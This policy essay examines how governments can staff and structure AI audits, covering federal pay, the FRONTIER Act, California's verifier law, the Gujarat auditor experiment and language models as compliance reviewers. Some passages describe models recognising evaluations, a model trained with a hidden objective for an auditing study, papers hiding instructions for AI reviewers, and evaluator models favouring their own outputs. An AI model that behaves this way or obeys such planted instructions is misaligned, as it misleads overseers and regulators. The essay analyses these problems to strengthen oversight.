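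Higher pay attracts better applicants to government. In 2011 Mexico was recruiting staff for a development programme in poor municipalities, and each recruitment site offered either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month, chosen at random. The economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi reported in 2013 that the higher salary drew applicants who did better on tests of ability and had earned more in earlier jobs. These applicants were no less motivated by public service, and more of them accepted the job.

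That was a difference of one third. A specialist who leaves a $1 million package at an AI company for a top federal salary of $195,200 gives up four-fifths of her income. A somewhat higher salary would therefore mainly attract people already willing to take a large pay cut.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would let CAISI pay critical technical experts above the federal scale. It would also authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. That amount would support about 225 people at the cost per person in IFP's larger estimate. Raising 20 senior researchers from $195,200 to $400,000 would add about $4 million a year in salaries, or about 4% of that budget.

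American agencies can also borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and one another, but IFP calls such loans piecemeal and thinks they would not be enough even for its limited version of CAISI. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation that could pay for large fellowship programmes at NIST. Industry could donate to the foundation, so AI companies might help to fund the people who test their models.

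The Great American AI Act would also limit what borrowed staff can do. Temporary fellows and the heads of their agencies would have to certify that the fellows will not perform inherently governmental functions. A fellow could test a model, but a permanent official would probably have to decide what to do about the result.

Talent programmes mostly publish counts of the people they hired. The Biden administration said in October 2024 that its "AI talent surge" had brought more than 250 AI specialists into the federal government. That shows that a government can recruit quickly, but not whether agencies then wrote better contracts or caught more faulty systems. In early 2025 the next administration dismissed many recently hired federal employees, and *TIME* reported that AI specialists were among them.

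Even without dismissals, short appointments are an inefficient way to build skill. If a fellow needs six months to learn how an agency works and leaves after two years, the agency gets only 18 months of fully productive work. The public may still benefit if she then becomes an independent auditor, but probably less if she joins a developer.

The strongest objection to relying on hiring is that officials can ignore the people they hire, as they ignored CAISI's in June.

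### Rules that need fewer interpreters

A precise rule such as the four-fifths rule saves agencies from repeating the same work, though New York City's auditors still disagreed about how to apply their formula.

The main cost is keeping the rule up to date after publication. If that took five specialists at IFP's figure of $350,000 each, it would cost $1.75 million a year. For frontier models, the specialists might also have to start again with each new generation.

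The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that could go out of date. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with half as many after eight months and an eighth as many after two years. The later model would be just as dangerous but fall below the threshold.

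According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the official in charge could raise the threshold by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. Raising it would spare smaller developers as computing gets cheaper, and the largest companies would probably stay above it because they keep training bigger models. But Congress would have to act again to cover a small company that had cheaply copied last year's most dangerous capability.

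The bill's financial thresholds leave a similar gap. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue that have also spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A company that had spent $20 billion but earned only $4 billion would escape them. The bill does count a company's affiliates, which makes it harder to get under the limits by splitting the business up.

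Companies can also pass a precise test without doing what it was meant to ensure. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution during it. Although the limit was clear and regulators measured it correctly, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy when they put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. AI models that recognise an evaluation pose the same problem, so even a good specification needs someone who is free to test in ways it does not prescribe.

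### Private verifiers under licence

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private auditor that a government has approved to assess AI systems. The government sets the qualifications and general aim, and several organisations develop their own methods instead of following one test fixed in law. Fathom, the group that sponsored California's IVO bill, argues that competing verifiers can improve their tests as the science advances. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, argues that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator.

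California was the first state to pass such a law, but legislators weakened it before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the earlier versions. In the first, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier.

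By June 2026 the bill had become a plan for a seven-member public commission to write standards for AI audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records support from AI safety groups and opposition from technology trade associations. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither the commission nor the presumption. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating verifiers, and each applicant will propose its own benchmarks and methods. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

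California does not require companies to hire a verifier. A verifier's annual report to the state covers its methods, governance and funding, but does not have to include its findings about any company. A bad assessment therefore has no automatic consequence. If someone later sues over harm from the system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The federal proposals would make verification compulsory for some developers:

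| | California's SB 813 | Draft Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law from 1 January 2027 | Not introduced as of July 2026 | Introduced on 23 July 2026 |
| Who approves verifiers | Government Operations Agency | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must hire one | Nobody | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers above the $5 billion revenue and $10 billion spending limits |
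| What follows from a bad report | Nothing automatic | The verifier reports to CAISI and may refer violations to federal or state attorneys general | If the risk is imminent, the verifier must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours |

The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. It would also protect verifiers from claims for losses caused by models they had audited. This might persuade more organisations to enter the market, but it would remove one reason for verifiers to be careful. Transformer points out that developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. The draft would also override some state AI laws, and Transformer reports that Democratic opposition to this part left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

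The FRONTIER Act grew out of the same work, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says an ordinary auditor would check whether a developer follows its own framework, while a licensed verifier would assess whether the framework is good enough. Few existing audits attempt the second task.

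After an alert from a verifier, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

If a danger were not imminent, the verifier would have more to interpret, because it would have to judge whether a developer had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That judgement is political as well as technical. A verifier that thinks a model will speed up cancer research might accept a risk that another would reject, and the bill's definition does not settle which of them is right.

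The bill also takes the shortage of auditors into account. Existing developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the government first licenses one with capacity to take the work (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If no qualified organisation applied, the duty to hire one would never begin. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work, so a small organisation could hire biologists for one assessment instead of employing them all year.

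LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills cleared by committee had reached the House floor. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. A developer may want audits to win customers' trust, but it may also want the bill to stop states from imposing new duties on the same subjects.

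The cost would be small for the developers the FRONTIER Act covers. A moderately thorough audit, at $1 million or more, is at most a few hundredths of one per cent of $5 billion in revenue. Competition between verifiers is a bigger worry, because a developer can choose the one it expects to be most lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests by more than 11,000 private garages licensed by New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby were more likely to pass a car, and more likely to lose the customer if they failed it.

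A licensing office can punish lenient auditors only if it can detect their leniency. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that inspects American financial auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Its inspectors would have to know enough about frontier models to recognise when a test is obsolete. Licensing would reduce the number of experts the government needs, but the government would still have to employ some of the best.

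### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants likely to pollute heavily had to send the state regulator an environmental audit every year, and each plant too used to choose and pay its own private auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator over two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*.

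Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system had four features:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and nothing from the plant.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditor's measurements.
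- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The research team also measured pollution at plants in both groups, so it could check the auditors' reports. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly where the plant was not paying them. They already knew how to measure pollution, so more training would not have fixed the problem.

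Across the pollutants measured, these plants' emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, a modest average change relative to how much plants differ from one another. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once accurate reports reached the regulator, which could order a plant to close. Honest audits might have reduced pollution much less without that power.

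The experiment tested all four features together, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements. It is still much stronger evidence than anything available on AI audits, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random.

### What would differ for AI

Audits of hiring software resemble the Gujarat case fairly closely. They use a set formula, someone else can repeat the calculation, and at least 11 firms have published audits under New York City's law. The city could collect a fee from employers, assign them audit firms at random and recalculate a sample of the firms' ratios. It could run this as an experiment by starting with half of the employers.

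Frontier developers are harder to fit into such a system. Suppose five organisations can audit a frontier developer, but only two of them have specialists in biological weapons. A random draw would pick one of the other three 60 per cent of the time. Drawing only from the two qualified organisations would solve that, but each would then audit the same developer about half the time and get to know its staff well. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could form a joint team. That would widen the range of skills but leave fewer independent teams to choose from.

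Repeat checks are also more difficult for AI models than for chimney emissions. Two technicians who put a probe in the same chimney should get roughly the same reading, but two capable evaluators may honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is. This makes it hard to reward evaluators for accuracy, because a bonus would require a correct answer to compare their findings with.

Researchers can test auditors by deliberately building a fault into a model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could use the model but not see its internal workings or training data, failed. A licensing body could run similar trials to check auditors' skill, but an auditor who passes might still not report a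 real fault in a paying client's model.

Central payment could go ahead without random assignment. If ten developers each needed a $1 million audit a year, the fund would need $10 million plus administration. The FRONTIER Act would already charge large developers fees for a public register, so Congress could add the cost of audits to those fees. As written, the bill lets developers choose and pay their compliance auditors, but payment can't depend on the result and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. California's law has a similar rule on payment. These rules stop a developer from paying for a particular finding, but an auditor can still hope that a lenient report will get it hired again the next year.

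Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and urgent research into other ways to pay auditors. Evaluators paid from a fund would still depend on developers in other ways, as METR does for access.

A government that assigns auditors could abuse that power as well. An administration hostile to one developer might send it an auditor who shares that hostility. A public draw from a fixed list of qualified organisations would reduce the risk, provided officials did not also control who got onto the list.

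### Language models as interpreters

AI models may eventually do much of this work. In minutes, a model can compare a vendor's documents with a legal requirement, suggest a contract clause, or look for contradictions between a test report and the data behind it. For the welfare office, it could propose a minimum sample size, which a busy lawyer might forget to include. The office would still have to decide how many honest claimants it is willing to send for a fraud check.

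Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) built *AIReg-Bench* to test how well language models judge compliance with the EU's AI Act. They used a language model to write 120 extracts from the technical documents of invented AI systems. Legal experts and several language models then rated how far each system complied with a particular article of the Act, and the best models' ratings came close to the experts'.

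Those models date from 2025. Today's are considerably more capable and would probably score higher, but the test's main limits would remain. The extracts describe imaginary products, so nobody can check the descriptions against a real system. Agreement with lawyers also shows only that a model reads a document as they do. If a developer left a dangerous model out of its records, both the lawyers and the language model would miss it.

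Reading documents is still a large part of a regulator's work. Suppose an authority receives 1,000 compliance files, 50 of which describe a violation, and a language model flags 90 per cent of those 50 and 10 per cent of the rest. Staff then read 140 files instead of 1,000, including 45 of the 50 that describe a violation. The other five are among the 860 unflagged files. This would greatly help an authority with three specialists, as long as it also checked a random sample of the unflagged files.

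Vendors would adapt once they knew that a model reads their files first. They could use their own model to rewrite a file until it passes, without changing the product. Some people will also try to manipulate the reviewing model directly. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a positive assessment. Software can remove hidden text, but persuasive and misleading prose is harder to filter out.

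The company under review might also supply the model that reviews it. An agency that uses ChatGPT to assess OpenAI's compliance relies on OpenAI for both the evidence and part of the judgement. This could bias the review even if the company doesn't intend it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models rated their own summaries above those of others, even when human readers saw no difference in quality. If a developer drafts its safety documents with its own model, the same model may rate them too highly.

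Using a competitor's model avoids this direct conflict, but the competitor may gain from an unfavourable finding, and the developer will object to sending it confidential documents. Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Agreement among three models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts.

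An agency could instead run an open model on its own computers, which would keep the files private and stop a supplier from changing the model without notice. It would need engineers and might have to accept a less capable model. The agency can test any model by mixing in files with known violations and counting how many the model finds. Senior specialists have to write those files, so AI reduces the need for routine reading much more than the need for specialists.

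Brundage and colleagues mention another use for AI, which is to summarise or analyse information too sensitive for a developer to show to an auditor. Auditors could then learn something about the material without seeing it. But if the developer runs the model that writes the summary, it controls what the auditor learns. The auditor should at least be able to choose the model, write the questions and compare a random sample of summaries with the originals.

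### Where capacity and independence conflict

| Remedy | Effect on capacity | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Public experts | Adds skilled people, slowly | Higher, unless industry funds or lends them |
| Precise rules | Cuts the number of people needed for common cases | Higher if public officials write and update the rules |
| Licensed verifiers | Could attract private money and staff | Low if developers choose and pay them |
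| Assigned and centrally paid auditors | Adds nobody, and may exclude some | Higher |
| AI models | Cuts routine reading | Depends on who supplies and checks the model |

The two aims conflict most in frontier auditing, because the people who know the most have often worked for a developer. Suppose 60 people are qualified to lead such audits. If 20 own shares in a developer and another 15 left one in the past two years, a ban on shareholders and a two-year waiting period for former employees would reduce the pool to 25. Dropping both rules would more than double the number of audits, but readers would have good reason to distrust many of them.

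The loss would be smaller if the strictest rules applied only to lead auditors, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for shareholders. A government can also pay people during the waiting period, for example to write specifications or train public staff. Paying 15 people $350,000 a year each for two years would cost $10.5 million.

Embedding evaluators inside a developer involves a similar tradeoff, because rotating them to avoid cultural capture requires more people. With only a handful of qualified teams, short rotations could leave every team either still learning how a company works or leaving it.

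For ordinary products the conflict is much milder. A clear specification lets more auditors do the work, which makes random assignment practical. New York City could therefore adopt the Gujarat system now for audits of hiring software. For frontier developers, a central fund and a ban on choosing their own auditors could come first, and random assignment could follow once there are enough audit teams.
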